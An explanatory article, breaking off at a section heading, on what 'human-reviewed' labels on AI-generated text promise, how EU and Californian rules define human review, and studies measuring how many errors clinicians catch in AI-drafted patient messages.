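# Human-reviewed labels on AI-generated content and whether they deliver what they promise

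## What a human-reviewed label claims

A human-reviewed label is a statement to readers that a person checked an AI-generated text before it reached them. News sites print these labels beneath articles, hospitals add them to patient messages drafted by software, and law firms and schools give similar assurances about their own documents. The practice developed alongside large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which came into wide use after 2022. These models produce fluent prose on almost any subject, but some of it is false, and the false sentences read as smoothly as the true ones. An organisation that wants the speed of machine drafting without the mistakes can have a person check the drafts and use the label to inform readers of the check.

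Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* cites an earlier survey by the same organisation, which advises newsrooms on earning their audiences' trust. In that survey, 91.5 percent of respondents called it very important to learn whether and how a person had reviewed content before publication. Readers usually get a sentence or less, in words that can mean several things.

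### Three labels that are easy to confuse

An AI-disclosure label states that AI generated or altered a text, whether or not anyone checked it. The European Commission offers free icons for this purpose, and PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) names the two most specific as "Fully AI-Generated" and "Partially AI-Modified". Publishers can choose other wording. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* explains that displaying an icon does not by itself prove that a publisher has met its legal duties.

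In May 2024, Gannett, which owns hundreds of newspapers in the United States, began putting AI-written bullet points called "Key Points" at the top of its journalists' stories. A note at the foot of each article disclosed the AI's role in the Key Points and described them as "reviewed by a journalist before publication", according to America's Newspapers' *Newspaper conglomerate Gannett is adding AI-generated summaries*. The note also stated that AI was not used in the rest of the article, so the claim of review applied only to the summary.

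A human-made label states that a person, not AI, produced the text. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, licenses a mark for books that shows the words "Human Authored" in a circle around a human silhouette. Its *Human Authored Usage Guidelines* require the whole text to be written by people, apart from trivial contributions such as those from an AI-powered spelling or grammar tool. The Guild relies on authors' word, requiring them to register each book and attest that it meets this condition. Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism, has its own "human made" badge and goes further by running articles through AI-detection software and editorial checks before publishing them. Abu-Fadel (2026) noted in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified ‘human-made’ news outlet* that the announcement gave no accuracy or false-positive rates for the detection.

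The labels can be told apart by what would make each one false. "Human Authored" is false if AI wrote even one chapter, Gannett's note is false if no journalist looked at the summary, and "Fully AI-Generated" is false if a person wrote half of the text. Read literally, none of the labels would be made false by a factual mistake in the text.

In practice, labels about who made the content and labels about who checked it overlap. The Commission intends its "Fully AI-Generated" icon for content made without human editorial control, so the icon covers checking as well as authorship. *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a study of ways to display how much of a news story came from AI, cites research in which people took even a bare "AI-generated" label to mean that no human had any input. Some rules also accept human review in place of disclosure. The EU's AI Act waives the duty to label a text if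 a person has reviewed it and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it. Apple doesn't require publishers in its news app to disclose the use of AI for research or editing if a journalist wrote the article and vetted all the information.

A reader who sees no label cannot tell whether a text was written without AI, drafted by AI and approved by an editor, or produced with AI that the publisher did not disclose. A 2025 audit of 186,000 articles in 1,500 American newspapers, reported by Fast Company Middle East, estimated that about 9 percent were partly or fully AI-generated and that only about 5 percent of those carried a disclosure.

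### Four claims in a few words

The article in which Abu-Fadel described Press Gazette's badge carries its own human-reviewed label. The Media Copilot, the site that published it, lists a generative AI program as the author and Abu-Fadel as the editor. According to a notice at the end, such posts are "drafted with AI and then carefully edited" by the site's staff, and this process gives readers more "while preserving accuracy and quality".

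"Drafted with AI" is a claim about origin. "Carefully edited" is a claim about process, that somebody worked on the draft. "Preserving accuracy" is a claim about outcome, that the finished text is true. The site also names an editor, which comes close to a claim about responsibility, that an identifiable person or company will answer for what it published.

Readers who see only "reviewed by our editors" have to guess how many of these claims the publisher is making. The label could mean as little as that an editor opened the file, or as much as that AI wrote the text, an editor checked it, it is now correct, and the publisher will stand behind it. If something goes wrong, the publisher can defend the narrowest reading even though readers relied on the widest. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because the wording fits both.

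Each claim needs a different kind of proof. Drafting records would show where a text came from, and a log of who checked it, and against what, would show how it was reviewed. Only a comparison with reliable sources can show whether the text is accurate. Editorial responsibility means that a named person or organisation is legally responsible for publishing the text, whether or not anyone checked it. For example, a newspaper that libels someone is liable even if no editor read the article before publication.

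Publishers' notices can make stronger claims about responsibility than about checking or accuracy. Inquisitr, an American news site, accepts responsibility in its standing *AI disclosure* for everything it publishes, however it was produced. The notice also acknowledges that AI output can be wrong, and commits the site to checking that output against reliable sources and correcting mistakes "when we find them". It is firm about responsibility and moderately specific about process, but it doesn't guarantee the outcome. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), which the journalism institute wrote for newsrooms to adapt, has journalists "remain responsible" for everything they publish but only "strive to verify" what AI created, so a newsroom could adopt that wording and check only half of its AI text without breaking a promise.

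Longer labels tend to add detail about process and responsibility, but not about outcomes. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) sorts current news labels into one-line labels and detailed ones that specify human oversight, editorial accountability and a way to report errors. Including a way to report errors is sensible, and it also acknowledges that some will get through. For an experiment, Trusting News built labels up piece by piece, disclosing that AI was used, then how, then that a human reviewed the result, then why. None of those pieces covered how often the human review works.

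### The case for relying on the label

What a publisher can honestly vouch for is mostly process. What a reader wants is accuracy. To get from the one to the other, and to be justified in doing so, a reader has to accept five premises:

1. A competent person examined the substance of the text.
2. Such an examination catches most serious errors.
3. The published text is the text that the person examined.
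4. Readers take the label to mean what it can support.
5. An outsider can verify that the examination took place, that it works, and that nobody changed the text afterwards.

A text can be called "reviewed" without the competent examination that the premise requires. In a substantive review, someone competent in the subject examines what the text says, including its facts. Someone who knows nothing about the topic can still check tone, house style or spelling well. The German news agency dpa (2026) directs its journalists to see that every AI-assisted version of a story is "editorially reviewed and factually verified", so it evidently did not think that editorial review covered factual verification. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* likewise excludes spell-checking from what counts as human review.

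An expert who properly examines the content may still miss errors, so the review's success is a separate premise that has to be tested by measurement. Good intentions and professional qualifications make success more plausible, but they don't show whether a radiologist or a subeditor finds three errors in ten or nine in ten.

A human-reviewed label implies that the published text is the text someone reviewed, which can easily be false. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of how much detail readers want, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) showed participants labels they had adapted from newsroom practice. One described an AI tool that added a layer of editing to the text "just before it was published". If the tool runs after a journalist signs off, nobody has reviewed the published version. Another label avoided this problem by specifying that human editors had reviewed "the final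 version". With summaries like Gannett's, an editor may later correct the body of an article but leave the approved summary at the top repeating the mistake. Nobody can review a chatbot's answer in advance, because the text does not exist until a reader asks for it. Poynter's template covers chatbots separately, replacing prior review with safeguards and regular monitoring.

The premise about readers can fail in two ways. Readers may take "a person read this" to mean "this is right", or they may see "AI" and discount a text that an expert checked line by line. Prajod and colleagues summarise earlier research in which readers often misinterpreted or ignored generic labels such as "This article was created using AI". A good label would produce calibrated trust, meaning that readers trust accurate texts more and inaccurate ones less. Whether the premise holds depends only partly on how good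 the review is. If reviewers caught very little and readers expected very little of them, the label would not mislead readers, but it would have little use.

The technical proposals for labelling web pages mostly record the publisher's own declaration rather than any outside verification. W3C's *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, a draft from a community group at the main standards body for the web, would let authors tag all or part of a page with the degree of AI involvement. The value "ai-assisted" is the author's own assertion that human review occurred. An earlier proposal, IETF's *AI-Disclosure Header* (2025), would send a similar declaration along with each web page. Its categories "ai-originated" and "machine-generated" differ mainly in how much a human reviewed or intervened afterwards. According to its security section, the field has no authentication and software should treat it as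 untrusted input.

Publishers often lack the means to check even the simpler question of whether AI produced a text. In *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*, Ponsford (2026) reported a survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists. Of these, 95 percent thought publishers should flag AI-generated content to readers, but 64 percent said their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised AI use. The survey accompanied the launch of a product that addresses this difficulty, so the 64 percent figure deserves some caution. Readers are less able to check than editors, who at least have access to the contributor and the drafts.

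### How many errors survive review

Three quantities make the premise about catching errors precise. All three concern serious errors, mistakes that could lead a reader to believe or do something harmful or importantly wrong, such as an incorrect dose or a nonexistent court case.

The draft error rate is the share of AI drafts that contain a serious error before review. The catch rate is the share of those erroneous drafts whose error the reviewer finds and corrects. Both halves of that definition matter: a reviewer who senses that a figure is off and replaces it with another wrong figure has caught nothing, and a draft with two serious errors counts as caught only if the reviewer corrects both. The residual error rate is the share of texts that still contain a serious error after review. If reviewers add no errors of their own, the three are related by

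residual error rate = draft error rate × (1 − catch rate).

Take 1,000 texts and vary the two inputs.

| Drafts with a serious error | Catch rate | Drafts corrected | Texts still wrong | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 | 7% |
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 | 1% |
| 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 | 0.2% |

The same label could truthfully appear on all four batches, although a reader of the worst batch is 35 times as likely to encounter a serious error as a reader of the best. The label doesn't show the draft error rate or the catch rate.

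The two middle rows show why good results are weak evidence of good review. A reviewer who misses most errors but works on reliable drafts leaves 14 bad texts, while a far better reviewer working on poor drafts leaves 10. The same two rows, read downwards, also describe a publisher that switches to a better AI model. Bad drafts fall from 100 to 20, but if the editors notice that the drafts are usually fine, start to skim, and catch 30 percent of the bad ones instead of 90, readers end up with more errors than before. The editors would have to catch at least half of the better model's bad drafts to keep errors from increasing.

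Reviewers can also introduce errors. An editor may "correct" an unusual but accurate spelling of a name, or cut the qualification that made a medical claim true. The formula then needs a second term for the sound drafts that review spoils:

residual error rate = draft error rate × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − draft error rate) × spoiling rate.

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers check 1,000 drafts and introduce a serious error into 1 percent of the sound ones. If 100 drafts are bad and reviewers catch 90 percent of them, 10 bad drafts remain and reviewers create 9 more. If 20 drafts are bad and reviewers catch 30 percent of them, 14 remain and reviewers create about 10 more, for a total of about 24. Publishing the drafts without review would have left 20, so review does net harm in the second case. As drafts improve, fewer reviewer errors are needed for review to do net harm.

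Word processors and publishing systems record edits, so an organisation can easily report how many drafts its reviewers edited. But the share of drafts edited is not a catch rate, because it includes edits to sound drafts, and a moved comma counts the same as a corrected dose. If 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and reviewers edit 400, they could have corrected all 100 or none of them. If reviewers edit only 20 drafts in another batch, they may be inattentive, or they may have fixed the only 20 that needed it.

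### What different kinds of evidence can show

Most of what the public knows about failed reviews comes from incident lists. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is Press Gazette's running tracker of AI mistakes at news outlets, from the Mississippi Free Press to The New York Times. Such a list proves that failures happen at organisations with professional editors, and individual cases can show how an error got through. But it can't provide a failure rate, because nobody compiling it knows how many articles were reviewed. Fifty incidents would be 1 percent of 5,000 reviewed articles, but 0.001 percent of five million. The number of failures is uncertain too, because an error enters the list only after somebody notices it and makes it public. If the list doubles in length in a year, the cause may be worse reviewing, more AI-drafted articles, or more people looking for mistakes.

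An audit of published text supplies the denominator needed to estimate the residual error rate. The auditor checks a defined set of finished texts, or a random sample, against their sources. The estimate is usually too low because auditors miss errors too. In January 2023 the technology site CNET reviewed 77 articles that it had produced with an in-house AI tool and that its editors were supposed to have checked. It corrected 41 of them, or 53 percent, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that only a "small number" needed substantial correction and that the others had minor faults, such as incomplete company names. Without the exact number, nobody outside CNET can calculate the rate of serious errors.

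Even a clean count of faults would not have established the editors' catch rate, meaning the share of faulty drafts they corrected. If all 41 faults had been serious, the rate could still have been anywhere from zero to 47 percent. It would be zero if only those 41 drafts had been faulty to begin with, and 47 percent if all 77 had been and the editors had corrected the other 36. An auditor would need the original drafts to work out the actual rate. The audit would also have to count errors, which the survey of 186,000 newspaper articles did not do. That survey has an excellent denominator, but it measured the use of AI.

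A seeded-error experiment measures the catch rate directly. The experimenter deliberately puts known errors, called seeded errors, into drafts and counts how many the reviewers correct without being told where they are. The experimenter knows every seeded error, including those that all the reviewers missed, so the denominator is exact. Comparing the text before and after review also shows which sound passages the reviewers made worse.

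The weakness of this experiment is that its result may not carry over fully to ordinary work. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a language model's own errors, which tend to blend into the surrounding text. People who know they are in an experiment probably read more carefully than usual. Experimenters also often need to plant errors in a large share of drafts to get enough data, and reviewers who have just found several mistakes keep looking for more. Each of these would make the measured catch rate higher than the real one. The experiment also cannot show how often real drafts are wrong, because the experimenter chose how many drafts would contain errors.

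An organisation that has both a seeded-error result and an audit can calculate the draft error rate by dividing the residual error rate by (1 − catch rate). A residual rate of 1.4 percent and a catch rate of 30 percent imply that 2 percent of drafts were wrong. The calculation holds only if both measured the same sort of reviewer working under the same conditions, the reviewers introduced errors into few correct drafts, and the planted errors were about as hard to find as the real ones. An organisation that keeps its drafts can avoid most of these assumptions by having a second expert recheck a random sample of those drafts.

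## What the law counts as human review

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required organisations that publish text in the EU to inform the public on a matter of public interest to disclose if AI generated or altered it. They are exempt if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exemption gives organisations a legal reason to have someone check AI-generated text before publication, because they can then publish it without a label, whereas Gannett used its note to announce a review.

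A newspaper can therefore have AI summarise its report on a town council's decision, have an editor check the summary, and publish it without mentioning AI or the editor. The absence of a label implicitly assures readers that either AI did not write the summary or someone checked it.

The labelling rule covers less text than readers may suppose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), it doesn't apply to private correspondence, a consultant's advice to a client, a chatbot's news summary for a single user, or most of what hospitals, law firms and schools send to individuals. Publishers don't have to label AI text they published before 2 August 2026. Where the law authorises it for fighting crime, the police can publish an AI-generated warning about a terrorist threat without human review or a label.

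The exemption for reviewed work applies only to text. An editor who has carefully checked a deep fake (an AI-made image, recording or video that could pass for a real one) still has to disclose that it is AI-made.

### The Commission's definition

The Act doesn't define human review. The Commission defined it in guidelines it published on 20 July 2026, which are available on its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

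Human review, in this definition, means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement of the subject deliberately examine the text's substance. The review must at least include fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and exercises that control in practice. A publisher needs only human review or editorial control, not both, but someone must also hold editorial responsibility.

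The law's definition of human review is close to what a careful reader would hope for, and stricter than some newsrooms' promises. The dpa rule that journalists verify the facts as well as edit the text would meet it. A newsroom that adopted Poynter's "strive to verify" wording and checked only half of its AI text would have to label the other half.

Editorial control is easier to claim than human review. The Commission asks human reviewers to know the subject and sets a fact-checking minimum for their review. It does not ask for subject knowledge under editorial control, where fact-checking is one of the grounds on which an editor may alter or reject a text. An editor-in-chief with no medical knowledge could argue that a health article qualifies because the editor had the power to stop it and decided not to. The Commission narrows this gap by excluding spelling and grammar checks, automated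 review, the mere existence of an editorial policy, and "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement", but does not say how much engagement is substantive.

A publisher also loses the exemption if AI makes a substantive change after the review. If a tool rewrites an article's opening for search engines after the editor has approved it, the publisher has to label the result or, presumably, have someone review it again. This helps ensure that the published text is the one the reviewer examined, but the rule covers only changes made by AI. The publisher keeps the exemption if a colleague cuts a vital qualification after approval. The wording leaves some doubt about smaller AI changes. The guidelines refer to AI that modifies, supplements or reformulates approved text, which would include a paraphrase, but also to "substantive" intervention, which might not.

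The fact-checking minimum for human review and the rule on later AI changes were both added after the draft that the European Commission (2026) put out for consultation in May.

The publisher should also make it easy to find the identity and contact details of the person, organisation or office that holds editorial responsibility. Listing them in a website's terms and conditions is enough. The Commission does not accept terms of use as a place for the AI disclosure itself, because users often don't read them, yet readers of exempted text may have to look there to find out who is responsible.

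The Commission's definition of human review doesn't address results. It sets no minimum for the share of errors a reviewer has to catch, the time spent or the share of claims checked. The reviewer doesn't need to be independent either, so a company's own staff can review its reports.

Publishers can also contest the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. The Act itself requires only "a process of human review or editorial control", and the Court could read that phrase more loosely than the Commission does.

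The definition of human review matters only to a publisher that omits the AI disclosure. If a news site prints "Written by AI and reviewed by our editors" prominently above an article that no editor opened, it has still disclosed the AI's role, which is all Article 50(4) requires. The false claim of review may break other laws, such as consumer protection law, but the AI Act doesn't regulate the wording of human-reviewed labels.

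### The definition applied to the Commission's examples

The guidelines list texts that qualify for the exemption and texts that don't. Three don't qualify: AI-generated articles on EU policy that a website posts without any deliberate review, a set of AI-generated articles that a second AI system reviews and edits before a human editor checks only the grammar, and a self-published AI-generated book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed. All three clearly fall outside the definition because nobody qualified has examined their substance.

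The examples that qualify are less helpful, because most of them assume adequate review without explaining what it involves. A newspaper's AI-generated summary qualifies if it "has been subject to editorial control" by the editor-in-chief. An editor can't tell from this whether to open the original article, compare every figure or just read the summary for sense.

An AI-generated public safety warning qualifies if a public official approves it before it goes out and the agency takes responsibility. The Commission describes the review only as approval, but to fit the definition, the official must also know something about the hazard and check the facts, since cursory approval doesn't count. During a flood, an official may have two minutes to confirm the river level, the affected streets and the evacuation route. The guidelines make no allowance for urgency, so the agency would still have to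 label the warning if the official only glanced at it.

A listed company's AI-generated sustainability report counts as human-reviewed after review by professionals "in relevant functions", such as compliance. Compliance officers know which disclosures the law requires, but they may be much less able to tell whether a factory's reported emissions are right. They also work for the company the report is about. An academic blog counts as human-reviewed after internal peer review, but a colleague may judge the argument sound without looking up the references.

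The definition doesn't specify whether fact-checking a translation of a human-written article includes checking the original's claims. A reviewer who compares the two versions can confirm that the translation is faithful, but a faithful translation repeats any error in the original, such as the wrong date for an election.

The Commission gives no example of a borderline case, though most disputes are likely to involve one. For instance, a general news editor might read an AI-drafted article on a new drug from start to finish, check the company's name and the price, and leave the trial results unchecked because they sound plausible. This is more than a grammar check, but the editor doesn't know the subject and has checked only two of perhaps twenty facts. On a strict reading, this does not count as human review, though it might count as editorial control.

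### A policy but no record

Organisations can show they comply with the labelling rules by signing a voluntary Code of Practice drafted by six independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final text on 10 June. According to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a note by the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão, the Commission judged the Code adequate on 8 July and a board of member states' representatives endorsed that view the next day.

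Commitment 4 of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) covers reviewed text. It asks signatories outside the regulated media to maintain a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy has to identify who holds editorial responsibility and outline the signatory's procedures and staff for review. Signatories do not have to "document individual instances" of review.

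Media companies that already work under editorial standards and media regulation, including self-regulation, can rely on their existing procedures, and the guidelines allow this whether or not they sign. But newsrooms built those procedures around human reporters, who can tell an editor whom they phoned and which documents they read. Nobody can answer such questions about an AI draft, so an edit thorough enough for a reporter's article may be too light for it.

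Earlier drafts required more evidence. Under the first draft, which the European Commission (2025) released in December, signatories would have recorded the date of each review and approval, and a reference to the final approved version, such as a file name or web address. The second draft, which the European Commission (2026) released in March, still called for "minimal documentation" that texts had been reviewed, but no longer required the date or the version. The Commission said this draft would make it easier for publishers to rely on existing practices. By June the drafters had replaced the documentation with the policy and added the sentence that frees signatories from recording individual reviews.

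In July the Commission published its rule on changes that AI makes to a text after a reviewer has approved it. To apply it, an inspector needs to know when the reviewer approved the text and which version they saw. Under the first draft of the Code, the inspector would have had both facts. Under the final version, a signatory questioned about an unlabelled article can produce its policy and the name of the responsible person, but neither would show that anyone had opened the article.

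Signatories can keep fuller records, and signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. The authorities will concentrate on whether signatories have followed the Code. Other organisations have to demonstrate compliance in some other adequate way and can expect more requests for information. The European Commission (2026) listed 219 signatories of the Code's section on labelling on 18 November, including Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites.

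The Code's scope is also flawed. The Act exempts a text from labelling only if it has been reviewed and has a legally responsible publisher, so a text that lacks either needs a label. In the Code, Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to label only text that lacks both. Read literally, the Code would let a signatory that skipped the review but accepted legal responsibility leave its text unlabelled, which would break the Act. This is probably loose drafting, and the Act prevails over the Code in any case.

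### Fines and complaints

National market surveillance authorities, which police EU product rules in each member state, do most of the enforcement. The European Commission says its AI Office has a limited role, mainly where one company provides both the AI model and the system built on it. An organisation that breaks the labelling rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A media group with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €30 million, and a small news site with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

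The authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement. Readers will seldom have such grounds, because a missing label is an infringement only if AI produced the text and nobody reviewed it properly, and usually only people who work for the publisher know whether both are true. Employees and former contractors are therefore better placed to complain. If a publisher has no per-item records (logs of who checked each text and against what), an authority investigating it will have to rely largely on what the staff remember.

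### California's rule for patient messages

California regulates the sort of private message that the EU rule leaves out. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), in effect since 1 January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices only when they use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human.

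The one-sentence exemption, as reproduced in Legalfina's *Section § 1339.75*, applies to a message "read and reviewed" by a "human licensed or certified health care provider". Such a message needs neither the disclaimer nor the contact instructions. The requirement to include them was still in force in August 2026, when the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), a state licensing body, described it as existing law in the same terms.

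California's exemption specifies who must review a message but is vague about what the review must involve. *AI in Medicine* (2024), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, noted that the level of review required is unclear. A doctor who reads a message once and presses "send" has arguably read and reviewed it, even without opening the patient's record to check the dose. The exemption also doesn't require the reviewer to know the patient or work in the relevant specialty, so a dermatologist could clear a message about heart medication.

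Unlike California's rule, the EU guidelines describe the examination in some detail, but they let the publisher decide who has relevant knowledge. A stricter rule could combine California's licensed reviewer with the guidelines' requirement to examine the substance and check the facts.

AB 3030 also has weaker sanctions on paper. Duane Morris' *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that the law sets no specific penalties. Violations by physicians go to the state's medical boards, according to the California Legislature's *AB 3030*. A board can act against a doctor's licence, which many doctors would fear more than a fine. But like the reader of an unlabelled article, a patient who receives a message without a disclaimer has little reason to complain, because the message looks like any other from the clinic.

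### The dispute over the exemption

Supporters of the exemption can argue that a bare "AI" label may lead readers to discount work that an expert has corrected. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to pay for review, which would bring them no legal benefit if they had to print the same label on reviewed and unreviewed text.

Press freedom is another argument in favour. An authority that can demand a newsroom's review records might learn which stories an editor delayed, what a lawyer advised, or who supplied a document. Bontcheva and colleagues state that Commitment 4 must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of journalists' sources.

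Under the exemption, readers aren't told that AI was used, which many of them want to know. In exchange, they get an assurance of human review that they can't check and may not know exists. The British law firm Slaughter and May (2026) observed that the EU rules should in theory help people understand which content involved AI. The exemption defeats that purpose for text. Readers may also care about AI's role for reasons that fact-checking can't address, such as wanting to support publications that pay human writers.

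The label's stated purpose makes the exemption harder to defend. According to a recital in the Code, disclosure is meant to inform people of a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. But an article drafted by AI still has an artificial origin after an editor verifies it. Exempting reviewed text makes sense only if the label is at least partly a warning that nobody has checked the content. The Commission seems to want the label to indicate both origin and reliability. On its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page, it says it hopes disclosure will help people calibrate their trust in AI, which disclosure can hardly do if the label has no bearing on reliability.

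The concern about stigma is legitimate, but it is at least as good a reason for a more informative label as for no label. "Drafted by AI, checked by our health editor" would tell readers about both the origin and the review. Experiments would need to test whether readers would then judge the text more fairly. Similarly, some courts already require lawyers to certify in writing that they checked AI-drafted filings.

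Administrative burden is a better argument than press freedom for dropping the records in the Code's first draft, particularly for small organisations that would have to keep the log by hand. Larger publishers often use software that already stores the time of approval and the approved version, so dropping the records would save them little work. Press freedom is a good reason to keep inspectors away from reporters' notes, but a much weaker reason to drop these records, since a date and a file name needn't reveal a source. It also doesn't justify exempting an airline or a jeweller.

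The lack of records also weakens the argument about incentives, because the exemption rewards careful review only to the extent that someone can tell it from careless review. A publisher that pays for an hour of expert review and one that has someone glance at the headline can both leave the label off, and an inspector who asks for proof may receive the same policy document from each.

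## What clinicians catch in AI-drafted medical text

Neither the EU guidelines nor California's AB 3030 sets a minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch. Researchers have begun to measure how many errors clinicians catch in two kinds of AI-drafted text. The first is replies to messages that patients send their doctors through a patient portal, the secure messaging site of a hospital or clinic. The second is clinical notes, the records of visits, which software called an AI scribe drafts from audio of the conversation. A clinician should check each draft before it is sent to the patient or added to the medical record.

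### Twenty physicians and four bad drafts

In 2025 Joshua Biro and colleagues published an experiment in npj Digital Medicine. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. The researchers had deliberately put errors in four of the drafts, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them. One draft misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's illness as a stomach bug when the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that needs emergency care.

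Only five of the 20 physicians caught the ketoacidosis. Five to seven corrected each of the other errors, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). One physician corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each "sent" at least one reply containing an error. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the bad drafts.

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent the faulty drafts unedited. For each error, then, at least four others edited the draft but left the mistake in. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of review would have recorded those four as having reviewed the message.

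PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that, in a survey afterwards, 75 percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90 percent that they were trustworthy. Of the 15 physicians who called the drafts safe, at least 14 had sent a reply containing an error, since 19 of the 20 physicians in the study had done so. Their opinion is understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound and the physicians had missed most of the errors in the rest. But a hospital therefore can't find out whether review works by asking its doctors. California's AB 3030 would arguably have let all the faulty replies go to patients without a disclaimer, because a licensed physician had read each one.

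In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani, who co-authored the experiment, offer several explanations from earlier research. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Another is that seeing a plausible diagnosis on the screen makes less likely ones harder to think of. The experiment didn't test these explanations against each other, but other trials had similar results. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found that physicians' diagnoses worsened as an AI tool malfunctioned. Biro and Ratwani suggest that software could highlight critical passages, such as drug names, for the doctor to verify. This might have helped with the misspelled drug, but not with a diagnosis missing from the draft,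 because there would be no text to highlight.

### How many bad replies would reach patients

The experiment measured how often clinicians caught errors, but not how often AI drafts contain them. An older study gives a rough figure for that. For *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (2024), Chen, Guevara and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 draft replies in 2023 to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists made 156 assessments of the drafts, with two of them assessing some of the same drafts. In 11 assessments, or 7.1 percent, the oncologist thought the draft posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and in one, a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the patient's situation was.

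If 7 percent of drafts contain a serious error and doctors catch a third of them, then 70 out of 1,000 drafts have serious errors. Doctors correct about 23 of these, and about 47, or 4.7 percent of all drafts, reach patients uncorrected.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models probably make fewer such errors. If 1 percent of drafts were bad, doctors with the same catch rate would send about 7 bad replies in 1,000. The catch rate might well fall, because Biro's team noted that people tend to watch a more reliable system less closely. But even doctors who caught nothing would send 10, far fewer than the 47 that got past review in the first example. With these figures, the better model prevents more bad replies than the doctors' checking does.

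These numbers are all illustrative. The 7 percent comes from oncologists' opinions of GPT-4's replies to cancer patients, and the one-third comes from primary care physicians looking for four particular errors. Twenty physicians is also a small group, so if five of them catch an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be between about 11 and 47 percent.

The simulation may have made the physicians look worse or better than they are. At work, a doctor may know the child and remember a family history of diabetes, but may also have dozens of other messages waiting. Primary care physicians in the United States receive almost 50 a day, according to Biro and Ratwani. Four of the 18 drafts (22 percent) were bad, probably a far higher share than in ordinary work, which may have kept the physicians unusually alert. Since all 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, nobody knows how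 many would have recognised the ketoacidosis without one.

The calculation also assumes that doctors send every draft after checking it, but in practice they ignore most of them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, including several in working hospital systems. In three of those, clinicians used between 12 and 36 percent of the drafts. If they discard mainly the bad ones, fewer errors reach patients than the calculation predicts. But a low rate of use doesn't show that clinicians are good at spotting errors. Clinicians in one of the studies also complained about tone and relevance, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that correcting a draft can take longer than writing a reply.

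### Whose judgement the patient receives

Chen and colleagues also looked at how the drafts changed what the oncologists wrote. The oncologists first answered patients' messages themselves, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited versions 160.

Two physicians then sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as advice on self-care or an instruction to come in for an examination. The edited replies closely resembled the drafts and differed clearly from what the oncologists had written on their own. GPT-4 gave more education and self-care advice but was less likely than the oncologists to tell patients to come in. The oncologists also agreed with one another more when they worked from drafts. Their agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance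 and 1 is perfect agreement.

Chen and colleagues suspected that the oncologists had adopted the model's assessment of the case as well as its wording. This would be worrying because the model's most dangerous mistakes were about urgency. But the oncologists may have reviewed the drafts carefully and kept text they judged useful. A 34-word reply leaves out a lot that a patient might want to know, such as an accurate paragraph about side effects. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reports that 58 percent of the drafts were acceptable without editing. The published comparison measured how similar the replies were and did not count how many harmful drafts the oncologists had made safe.

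Either way, a patient who reads "reviewed by your doctor" may assume that the message contains the doctor's own opinion. It may instead contain an opinion that the doctor would not have formed alone but saw no reason to reject.

### From draft notes to signed notes

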